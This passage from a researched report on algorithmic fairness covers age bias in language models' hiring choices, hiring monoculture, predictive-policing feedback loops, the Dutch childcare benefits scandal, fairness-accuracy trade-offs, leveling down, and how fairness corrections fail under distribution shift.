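Age accounts for most of the remaining inequality. Post-training made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose an older candidate, and eight of the ten shifted in this direction. Changes by race and gender were less consistent. All ten post-trained models chose older candidates less often than younger ones, by about 1 to 13 points, and the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. One developer, AllenAI, publishes intermediate versions of its model, so the researchers could trace the change to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. During this stage, the age penalty rose from 5 to 10 points, and the weight the model gave to relevant skills also increased the most.

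These penalties look much larger than the 0.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable because the language models had to pick one of two candidates, whereas the companies could ignore everyone. The more telling difference is that the models were all biased in the same direction, while the companies varied in how they treated older applicants.

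The experiment is weaker evidence of how many people would be unable to find work, because all ten models judged the same two candidates for the same vacancy, while a real applicant faces different rivals at each employer. The results also depend heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked the models to rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates for the groups were below 1% with the base models and between 47% and 55% with the post-trained ones, and older candidates still did worse.

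### Does monoculture leave more people without jobs?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual objection to monoculture is mistaken. If employers all rank candidates in the same order, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on until the jobs are filled. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whichever algorithms the employers use. Varied algorithms can also leave out a good candidate whom every algorithm ranks second, if each employer hires a different favorite.

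This is a strong objection to reading the five-employer example as a prediction about unemployment. The employers in that example apply a fixed cutoff, so they also hire fewer different people when they share a model. The example still describes screening, where a rejected applicant never reaches a human recruiter. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who worked on the pymetrics study, holds that such an applicant has lost a real opportunity. Hedden and Raghavan reply that human consideration is worth little if it doesn't change who gets the job. The pymetrics study can't settle this disagreement because it analyzes recommendations rather than hires.

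The number of jobs also doesn't determine who goes without one. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm were extremely biased against some group, a single shared algorithm would certainly shut a group out, while a mixture might not. They also describe cases in which a mixture is riskier. But a mixture protects people best when the algorithms have different biases. If they all disfavor older applicants, as the language models did, an employer that switches vendors may keep much of the bias.

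### Decisions that become data

Bias can also build up in a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions affect the data it later learns from. In predictive policing, police use records of past crimes to choose where to patrol, and their patrols then add to the records. Ensign and colleagues analyzed this loop mathematically in 2018 with a model called a Pólya urn. The urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for the north of a city and blue for the south. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

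Suppose both areas have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either one finds a crime half the time. Because police used to patrol the north more, the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 blue. Over the next 100 patrols, the police can expect to find 30 crimes in 60 trips north and 20 crimes in 40 trips south. The urn now holds 90 red balls and 60 blue, so the north still has 60% of recorded crime. The new data seem to confirm the old data, even though both areas have the same amount of crime.

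A small difference in actual crime can grow into a large difference in recorded crime. Suppose the urn starts with 50 balls of each color, and a patrol finds a crime 50% of the time in the north and 40% of the time in the south. A fair comparison would put 56% of crime in the north. But each discovery in the north makes the next patrol more likely to go there. If chance fluctuations even out, the north's share of recorded crime reaches about 72% after 15,000 patrols and keeps moving toward 100%.

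The police could avoid this by dividing the crimes they find by the number of patrols they send, which would recover the 50% and 40% rates. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the loop but doesn't remove it, and those reports can also be biased. In a simulation of Bogotá in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate.

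Semsar and colleagues' own simulation, of Baltimore, gave mixed evidence on whether algorithms make bias worse. They compared predictive policing with hot-spot policing, an older approach that uses simpler statistics to send officers where past crime was concentrated. Both produced feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. With all crime records from 2018 and 2019 as training data, two of the methods sent a larger average share of officers to white neighborhoods, the opposite of the expected bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* likewise found, in a 2025 review and simulation, that feedback loops can reduce a bias as well as preserve or reinforce it.

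The housing-benefit model could have the same problem. If the city investigates only the people the model flags, it will find errors only among them. Group B's high rate of ineligibility will then seem well established, and the city will never learn how many errors it missed in group A.

### Results that are hard to dispute

People could correct more of these errors if they could see and challenge them. In the pymetrics data, each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters couldn't read them all, and a rejected applicant was unlikely to get a second look. Applicants also rarely know that several employers use the same system. Hedden and Raghavan recount how one company after another rejected a job seeker named Kyle Behm before he learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

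Officials have their own reasons to accept a model's output. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that such outputs can gain authority from an organization's rules and how it delegates work, without anyone judging them to be right. For example, if a caseworker has to write a justification for clearing a flagged file but not for investigating it, investigation becomes the easier choice. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in the city, fears officials will "hide themselves behind digital walls."

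### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud, which officials then examined. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

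The scandal became public in 2019. According to the Pulitzer Center, the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of whom were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt and some into poverty. The government resigned in 2021.

The model helped determine which parents came under suspicion, but people decided what happened to them. As the law was then interpreted, a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small error, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019. Officials also accused parents of intent or gross negligence on weak grounds and then refused them affordable repayment plans. In some cases, they stopped payments to hundreds of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those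 parents used, which required no risk score. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticized lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority.

The model concentrated the harm on certain groups, and the law and the officials made it severe. If the tax authority had selected files at random but kept the same penalties, families would still have lost tens of thousands of euros over small mistakes, though the burden would have fallen less heavily on people without Dutch citizenship. If it had kept the model but asked families to repay only what they had wrongly received, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but far fewer people would have been ruined.

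Redress was still incomplete in late 2026. The government had finished nearly all its full assessments of parents' cases and was working through claims for additional damages, according to the progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026). The government aimed to offer additional compensation to everyone entitled to it by the end of 2027. But one of the foundations handling these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In October, the government proposed a law to clarify the steps, deadlines and support for parents (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

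The scandal also affected children. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that, despite an earlier promise, the government would not for now re-examine the files of children the authorities had taken from their families. In November, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

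The compensation program has made errors in the other direction too. Sources told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognized at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid them €30,000 or more each, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry isn't reclaiming the money, but these cases slowed help for parents the state had actually wronged.

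### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the health-care study, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. An early experiment he worked on, using fictitious résumés, took months to show that employers discriminated and offered no obvious way to change their minds. By contrast, the health-care team could examine the algorithm's scores directly, and a new label removed most of the disparity they had found. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argued in 2020 that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. Hedden and Raghavan extend this argument to monoculture, because an investigator can trace outcomes to one shared algorithm more easily than to many different ones.

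The hiring research supports much of this. Kline and colleagues needed 83,000 applications to identify 23 companies that were very likely discriminating against Black applicants. Bone and colleagues asked each version of each language model 121,600 questions, and their final run took about 24 hours of computing time on a single processor. The company pymetrics could rerun its models to see how they would have treated a thousand people who never applied, but nobody could find that out about its clients by asking them. Centralization can also help human recruiters. In Kline's experiment, companies that contacted applicants from fewer phone numbers, a sign of more centralized recruiting, had much smaller racial gaps.

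Inspection is easy only for people with access. Bommasani and colleagues had an agreement that gave them pymetrics's data and barred the company from vetoing their findings. Most outside researchers have no such agreement, and rejected applicants have even less access. Inspectors also need to know which groups applicants belong to, and about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not reported their race.

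Bias audits must test each position separately, because pooled results can hide disparities. Across all positions, pymetrics's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which American guidelines treat a gap as possible evidence of discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, about 11% of positions had ratios below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The company had tried to remove bias from every model and had published reassuring pooled figures. To detect a bias that many vendors share, regulators would also have to compare models across employers, as Bone and colleagues recommend.

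Finally, someone must have the power and a reason to act on an inspection's findings. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm cooperated with the researchers, but a vendor whose customers are satisfied may see no need to. Even a prompt correction changes only future decisions. A government can switch off a risk model in a day, but the Netherlands is still compensating families seven years after the scandal became public.

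## Must a fairer system be less accurate?

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended. Both sets of figures were correct, and researchers then proved that a tool can meet both standards only in rare circumstances.

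This proof shows that some fairness criteria conflict with each other, though people sometimes take it to mean that fairness reduces accuracy. Whether a fairer system has to be less accurate is a separate question, and it depends on the label, the data and how many models the developers have tried.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analyzed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County, Florida. She explained the dispute with one equation, which applies equally well to the housing-benefit model. It has four quantities, each measured within one group:

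- p is the base rate of ineligibility.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are ineligible.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of ineligible people whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of n people, pn are ineligible, and the model flags (1 − FNR) × pn of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)n eligible people gives the false positive rate:

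FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in both groups 60% of flags are correct and the model misses 30% of ineligible people. The last two terms then come to 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.47. With a base rate of 20%, p/(1 − p) is 0.25 and the false positive rate is about 12%. With a base rate of 40%, p/(1 − p) is 0.67 and the false positive rate is about 31%. The city could lower the 31% rate to 12% and still have 60% of its flags correct only if the model missed 74% of the ineligible people in that group instead of 30%.

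In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a larger share of the white defendants who reoffended.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. It considered three conditions: scores should be calibrated within each group, the average score of ineligible people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of eligible people.

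If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p, the share of people in the group who are ineligible. Let x be the average score of ineligible people and y the average score of eligible people. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If x is the same in both groups and below 1, y has to be higher in the group with the higher base rate, so calibration conflicts with keeping both averages equal across groups. In the original benefit model, which is calibrated, eligible people have an average score of 15% in group A and 30% in group B.

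There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions, although one way to do so is to give everyone the same useless score. The other exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the situation is close to one of these exceptions. (For a tool that only flags people, it is enough that no flag is ever wrong. The false positive rate is then zero in both groups, whatever the base rates.)

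In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, Erman, Furendal and Möller call the two background conditions for the conflict "Imperfect Prediction" and "Base Rate Inequality." A city can sometimes change these conditions. Better records would improve prediction, and if group B's errors come from a confusing income form, a clearer form would lower the group's base rate.

Philosophers disagree about how much the theorems matter for fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Brian Hedden's view that calibration within groups is the only one of these statistical criteria that fairness requires, because without it the same score would mean different things for people in different groups. If Hedden is right, unequal false positive rates aren't unfair in themselves, and fairness is achievable despite the theorems. Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many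 groups at once, and only a perfectly accurate tool could be calibrated for all of them. Hu and Ben Green had earlier argued that conflicts between statistical criteria don't make fairness impossible. A city still has to decide which errors to equalize, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model.

### What a constraint costs

A city that has chosen one criterion can usually meet it. To see the effect on accuracy, suppose the city lists every rule it could use to flag applicants, with each rule's accuracy on the same applicants and labels, then crosses out every rule that fails the criterion. The best rule left can't be more accurate than the best rule on the full list, because it was on that list too.

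*The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) defines the "price of fairness" as the difference between these two best values. The price is zero if the best rule, or another rule tied with it, meets the criterion. Otherwise the constraint is binding and the price is positive.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how far the city lowers group B's false positive rate. Suppose the 300 people flagged in group B all had a 60% chance of being ineligible under the original benefit model, but a more precise version divides them into three sets of 100, with chances of 68%, 60% and 52%. To bring group B's false positive rate down to group A's 10%, the city cancels flags, starting with the lowest scores.

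| Flags canceled in group B | False positive rate in group B | Gap with group A | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30 points | 78.0% |
| 100 (everyone at 52%) | 24% | 14 points | 77.6% |
| 200 (also everyone at 60%) | 10.7% | 0.7 points | 75.6% |
| 206 (also six people at 68%) | 10% | 0 points | 75.4% |

Closing the first 16 points of the gap lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points, because a flag with a 52% chance of being right is barely better than no flag. Closing the remaining 14 points lowers accuracy by another 2.2. Plotted as accuracy against the gap, these results form the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of best combinations available from this model's scores. The curve is nearly flat at first and steepens as the gap closes.

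A city's system can also end up below the frontier. If the city cancels flags at random until the gap is gone, accuracy falls to 73.5% instead of 75.4%. The system could then become more accurate without becoming less fair. Accuracy and fairness conflict only once a system has reached the frontier.

Experiments have produced curves of roughly this shape. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) trained models on four datasets that fairness researchers often use, gradually giving more weight to fairness. Accuracy stayed fairly stable at small and moderate weights and dropped visibly at higher ones. Results were more erratic on the smallest dataset, which had 1,000 records of German borrowers.

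Accuracy also weights all errors equally. Canceling 206 flags spares 90 eligible people an investigation and lets 116 more ineligible people through, so the corrected model makes 26 more errors per 1,000 applicants. If a needless investigation does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a missed case, the corrected model does less harm than the original despite being less accurate.

### When the labels are wrong

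The argument about constraints assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose investigators recorded some honest mistakes on group B's forms as ineligibility. The original model flagged 180 people whom the investigators found ineligible, but 60 of them were in fact eligible. The city now cancels three in four of group B's flags at random.

| | Accuracy against the recorded labels | Accuracy against the truth |
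|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| After the correction | 73.5% | 76.5% |

An engineer with only the recorded labels would report that the fairness correction had lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, when it had actually made the decisions 4.5 points more accurate. Similarly, developers of the health-care algorithm trained on costs would have mistaken a fairer model's improvement for a loss if they had judged it by how well it predicted spending.

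A measured loss of accuracy can still be real, as it would have been here if the investigators had been right about those 60 people. To find out, someone has to check the labels, for example by having a new team reinvestigate a random sample of cases without seeing the original decisions.

### Equally accurate models

Developers usually find many models that are about equally accurate. Black, Raghavan and Barocas called this model multiplicity in 2022. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) summarizes their definition as models that perform equally well on a prediction task but differ in their internals. These models can also make errors about different people.

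For example, the original benefit model wrongly flags 120 eligible people in group B and misses 20 ineligible ones. Another model might wrongly flag 80 and miss 60. Both make 140 errors in the group, so overall accuracy stays at 78%, but the false positive rate in group B is 40% with the first model and 27% with the second. A team that compares models only by accuracy has no reason to prefer the second. If it also compares false positive rates, it can choose the second and narrow the gap by 13 points without losing accuracy.

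Multiplicity also means that some applicants will get a flag from one model but not the other, and the city can't tell them that the model it chose is more accurate. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that such conflicts can be harmful in medical or legal decisions but aren't inherently bad. Deliberate randomness can help when many organizations would otherwise all reject the same people, as in the hiring monocultures described earlier.

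The accuracy lost to a fairness correction can also vary between models. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested corrections that change a model's decisions after training and are meant to equalize the share of each group that gets a favorable decision. In the FairGround evaluation, the correction removed 96% to 97% of the gap between groups for three types of model. Accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for gradient boosting and 14.8 for logistic regression, but by only 1 point for a random forest.

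The random forest wasn't always the best choice, though. On a dataset about students, correcting it lowered accuracy by 7.6 points and widened the gap. On COMPAS data and a set of American census records, no correction lowered accuracy by more than 3.5 points, and one model became slightly more accurate. That gain is compatible with the argument about constraints, which compares the best possible rules on the same data. A trained model is rarely the best possible rule, so a change made for another reason can happen to improve it. These figures also overstate the accuracy lost to fairness itself, because the correction changed what the models were optimizing as well as adding a constraint.

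### Tests on public programs

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tested fairness corrections in four settings where a program could help only a small number of people. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, had to decide which apartment buildings to inspect first. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region most likely to drop out. The fourth setting was hypothetical and used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where teachers raise money for their classrooms, to choose 1,000 projects that might need help.

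The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected people who turned out to have the problem. They measured fairness by comparing recall, the share of people with the problem whom the program would reach, between groups. Without a correction, recall differed widely between groups in every setting. In Johnson County, it was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%.

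To correct a model, they kept the length of the list fixed and gave each group its own cutoff score. They chose the cutoffs that equalized recall in one period and then tested them on people from a later period. In Johnson County, this made recall nearly equal for Black and white people. In all four settings, precision changed by less than one percentage point, or fewer than 5 of the 500 people in Johnson County and fewer than 100 of the 10,000 students. None of these changes in precision was statistically significant.

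Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell so little because the programs selected so few people. People just above and just below a high cutoff are about equally likely to need help, so swapping some of them barely changes accuracy, much like canceling the 52% flags in the benefit model. They expect larger losses in programs that select more people, or where the data are much less predictive for one group than another. All four programs offered help or protection, so the results may not apply to systems that investigate or punish people.

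They also found a limit to what model multiplicity can do. In an early experiment with the Johnson County data, every model they trained had a significant racial gap before correction, so choosing the fairest one would not have been enough.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study, examined property taxes using 26 million home sales from 2,844 of the 3,007 counties in the United States. Local officials estimate what each home is worth, and the owner pays tax in proportion to the estimate. In 98% of counties, the estimates were regressive, meaning that officials valued cheap homes too high relative to their sale prices and expensive homes too low. Officials with little information tend to estimate values close to the local average. If they value a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $500,000 home at $450,000, the owner of the cheaper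 home pays two-thirds more tax per dollar of real value.

Smith and colleagues trained two models for each of 2,059 counties, one using three characteristics of each home and the other using as many as the data allowed. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. In another test, they added public census data about neighborhoods to officials' existing estimates in 1,619 counties. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and in the other nine, one improved while the other worsened.

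These gains don't contradict the argument about constraints either, because the researchers added information instead of imposing a criterion on the same data. Whether greater accuracy brings fairness also depends on the type of fairness. A perfectly accurate estimate would produce a proportional tax, but a perfectly accurate benefit model would still flag more people in group B. Smith and colleagues also say that trade-offs may be more common where officials already have good data and good models.

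Greater accuracy can also make property taxes less fair. Homeowners can appeal if they think the estimate of their home's value is too high, and a successful appeal usually makes the estimate more accurate. But in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals therefore correct many of the errors that hurt wealthier owners but leave most other errors in place.

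By another definition, a prediction is fair if it would stay the same when only traits such as the person's race or sex were changed. *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak, 2025) tests this on 14 datasets and finds that the predictions least sensitive to such traits also tended to be more accurate. For eight of the datasets, the trained models never used these traits. This suggests that some predictions need no correction by this definition, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when others are corrected. Even a model that ignores race can have very different error rates for different races.

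### Leveling down

A criterion that compares groups can be met by changing either group's results. The city could also equalize its false positive rates by flagging a third of the unflagged people in group A at random. This would send another 120 eligible people to a needless investigation, raise group A's false positive rate to 40%, and lower overall accuracy to 67%. The model would then meet the criterion without making anyone in group B better off.

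*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticizes this kind of result, which it calls leveling down. Leveling down is reaching equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. One of the paper's examples is cancer screening. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Developers who train it to close the gap while losing as little accuracy as possible may get a model that detects 70% in both. It would miss more cancers than before and find no additional ones in the worse-off group.

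Their alternative is a minimum rate that the model must reach for every group. If the minimum is 85%, the developers have to improve detection in the second group and have no reason to reduce it in the first. Without better data, they would have to lower the score at which doctors call patients from the second group for further tests. This would cause more false alarms and could reduce overall accuracy, but patients would get earlier diagnoses.

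Leveling down has happened in a deployed system. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as jobs and housing, so that the people who saw them would better match the people eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the disparities the settlement measured. But it also made the ads more expensive for advertisers, so fewer people saw them. The settlement's measures didn't require Meta to maintain the total number of views.

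In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, strong competition from other advertisers made it cheapest for a platform to equalize access by showing fewer opportunity ads to the better-off group. Simply requiring the platform to show as many of these ads as before prevented this.

Defenders of fairness corrections can reply that leveling down is not the usual result. Earlier studies had found it in image and language models, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, got a different result for models that use tables of personal data, as most lending and benefit systems do. They tested eight corrections on 44 tasks. Depending on the correction, disadvantaged groups got favorable decisions much more often in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and advantaged groups got them much less often in 31.3% to 62.5%. The corrections mostly moved benefits from advantaged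 groups to disadvantaged ones, which some people will still oppose.

Chen and colleagues then applied the best correction only to the disadvantaged groups. These groups still gained, the advantaged groups lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when everyone's decisions were corrected. The share of people who got a favorable decision rose by only about one percentage point on average. A lender might be able to approve the extra loans, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs can hire more people from one group only by hiring fewer from another.

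Another reply is that the objection to leveling down is strongest against the view that equality is good in itself, since that view seems to give a reason for a change that helps nobody. People can instead support equal error rates because they think a public body owes everyone the same care. On this view, a city that puts much more effort into avoiding errors in group A wrongs group B, whatever the error totals. The city could remedy this by taking more care over group B, but not by adding random flags in group A, since that would not be care for anyone.

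This reply needs an account of what people are owed, and existing accounts don't closely match the statistical measures of fairness. In 2022, the philosopher Sune Holm defended equal error rates with John Broome's principle of fairness, which concerns how to satisfy people's competing claims to a good. Castro and Loi object in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that Broome's principle here requires equal chances for individuals. Equal error rates concern only group averages, so two eligible people in the same group can have very different chances of being wrongly flagged.

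The computer scientist Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that a developer can make an algorithm select equal numbers of men and women in "a billion ways," many of which have nothing to do with why anyone wanted equal numbers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone propose that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it for that group without unreasonably compromising its predictions for others. In the cancer example, the original model would be unfair if developers could raise the second group's detection rate above 70% without making detection unreasonably worse for the first. But a model that detected 70% in both groups would no longer be less accurate for the second, so this standard doesn't rule out leveling down, whereas a minimum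 rate of 85% would. It also doesn't define an unreasonable compromise, and a frontier can show the city only what would be lost under each option.

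## Why do fairness corrections break when conditions change?

Developers tune a fairness correction on one set of data, and cutoffs that equalize results on that data may not equalize them on other data. The base rates, the people, or the way an organization measures them may change. The original data may also have included too few people from a small group to measure the system's errors for that group accurately, or someone may manipulate the system. Some fairness criteria still hold after changes that break others, so a city that expects its caseload to change has a practical reason to prefer one criterion over another.

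### When base rates change

Suppose the city corrects its housing-benefit model so that needless investigations burden both communities equally. It tunes the correction on old files that caseworkers had picked out as suspicious, where many of the applicants are ineligible. In these files, the model wrongly flags 30% of eligible people in group A and 25% in group B. A smaller share of group A is eligible, so wrongly flagged people make up 15% of each group. The city then runs the model on everyone who applies, and only 7% of them are ineligible.

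| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 25% |
| Base rate in the old files | 50% | 40% |
| False positive share in the old files | 15% | 15% |
| Base rate in use | 7% | 7% |
| False positive share in use | 27.9% | 23.3% |

The model has not changed, but group A now bears a larger burden than group B, and both bear far more than the city expected. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of people who are eligible. That proportion rose from 50% to 93% in group A and from 60% to 93% in group B, so group A's share grew faster. If the city had instead set both false positive rates to 25%, the shares would have been unequal in the old files (12.5% and 15%) but equal in use (23.3%).

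The example keeps the false positive rates fixed to isolate the effect of the base rate. In practice, these rates would probably change too, because an ordinary eligible applicant's file looks less suspicious than one a caseworker picked out.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) identifies which fairness criteria still hold after a change like this. The paper assumes that base rates can change by different amounts in each group, but that eligible and ineligible people in each group still have the same kinds of files as before. The false positive rate then stays the same, because it depends only on eligible people. The true positive rate, the percentage of ineligible people whom the model flags, also stays the same. A model that had equal error rates in both groups will therefore keep them.

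Equal flag rates, a criterion called demographic parity, usually don't survive. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

flag rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The last term is the false positive share. When p changes, so does the flag rate, unless the model flags eligible and ineligible people equally often, which would make it useless. Asiaee and Aryan proved that when base rates change, a model that beats chance in both groups can keep equal flag rates only if the change in group A's base rate, multiplied by the difference between its TPR and FPR, happens to equal the same product for group B.

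Flags can also become less reliable for one group than for the other. In the original benefit model, 60% of flags were correct in both groups. If both base rates fell to 10%, 40% of flags would be correct in group A and 20% in group B.

In simulated data, Asiaee and Aryan found that the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 percentage points however far the base rates moved, while the gap in flag rates grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points. This result supports choosing equal error rates when an organization expects base rates to change, but it doesn't show that they are the right goal.

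### When people or measurements change

Error rates that were equal across groups can become unequal if something besides the base rates changes. Amsterdam's corrected welfare model treated groups differently in a live pilot than it had in testing, and researchers have traced similar failures in medicine.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. The researchers trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two American states and counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other cases from the same service, but 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

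The researchers then tested what had changed and found several differences at once. The Colombian patients were older. Some conditions were more or less common even among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even among patients with the same age, sex and diagnosis. For one type of skin growth, for example, older women's cases typically included five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

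Another experiment tested a correction on a model that used the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether the patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The model was trained on general intensive care units at a Boston hospital and tested on the same hospital's cardiac units. Without a correction, accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both settings. A correction that equalized error rates across age groups reduced the gap to 0.8 points in the general units, but in the cardiac units the gap rose to 11.4 points. One likely reason is that the two settings had different patterns of unfairness. Patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than other age groups in the general units and better ones in the cardiac units, so a correction for the first pattern could easily worsen the second.

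In a larger experiment, reported in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that this doesn't always happen. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness by comparing how often the models missed illness in different groups. In Boston, several corrections closed large gaps with little loss of overall performance. One uncorrected model missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40.

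Yang and colleagues then tested whether the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere, using 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a way of grouping patients. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the ranking carried over almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). But the correlation was positive but weak in three combinations and negative in five, where models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. A hospital that bought the fairest model based on the Boston results could have ended up with one of the least fair.

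The models that did best elsewhere often contained the least information about patients' demographics. The researchers measured this by how well they could predict a patient's race, sex or age from a model's internal features. A model might, for instance, use signs of age as a shortcut for diagnosing heart disease, and the shortcut could fail in a hospital with different patients.

Measurements can also change while the patients stay the same. In *FairSAM*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on clean photographs and then given noisy or blurred ones. They measured disparity by comparing how much accuracy each group lost. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85% for younger people and from 90% to 75% for older people, the disparity is 10 points. An existing training method that makes models more resistant to noise helped some groups more than others, so they modified it to give every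 group equal total weight. Their measure captures only the unfairness that the noise adds. A model that was 20 points less accurate for older people on clean photographs would still get a perfect score if noise reduced accuracy equally for both groups.

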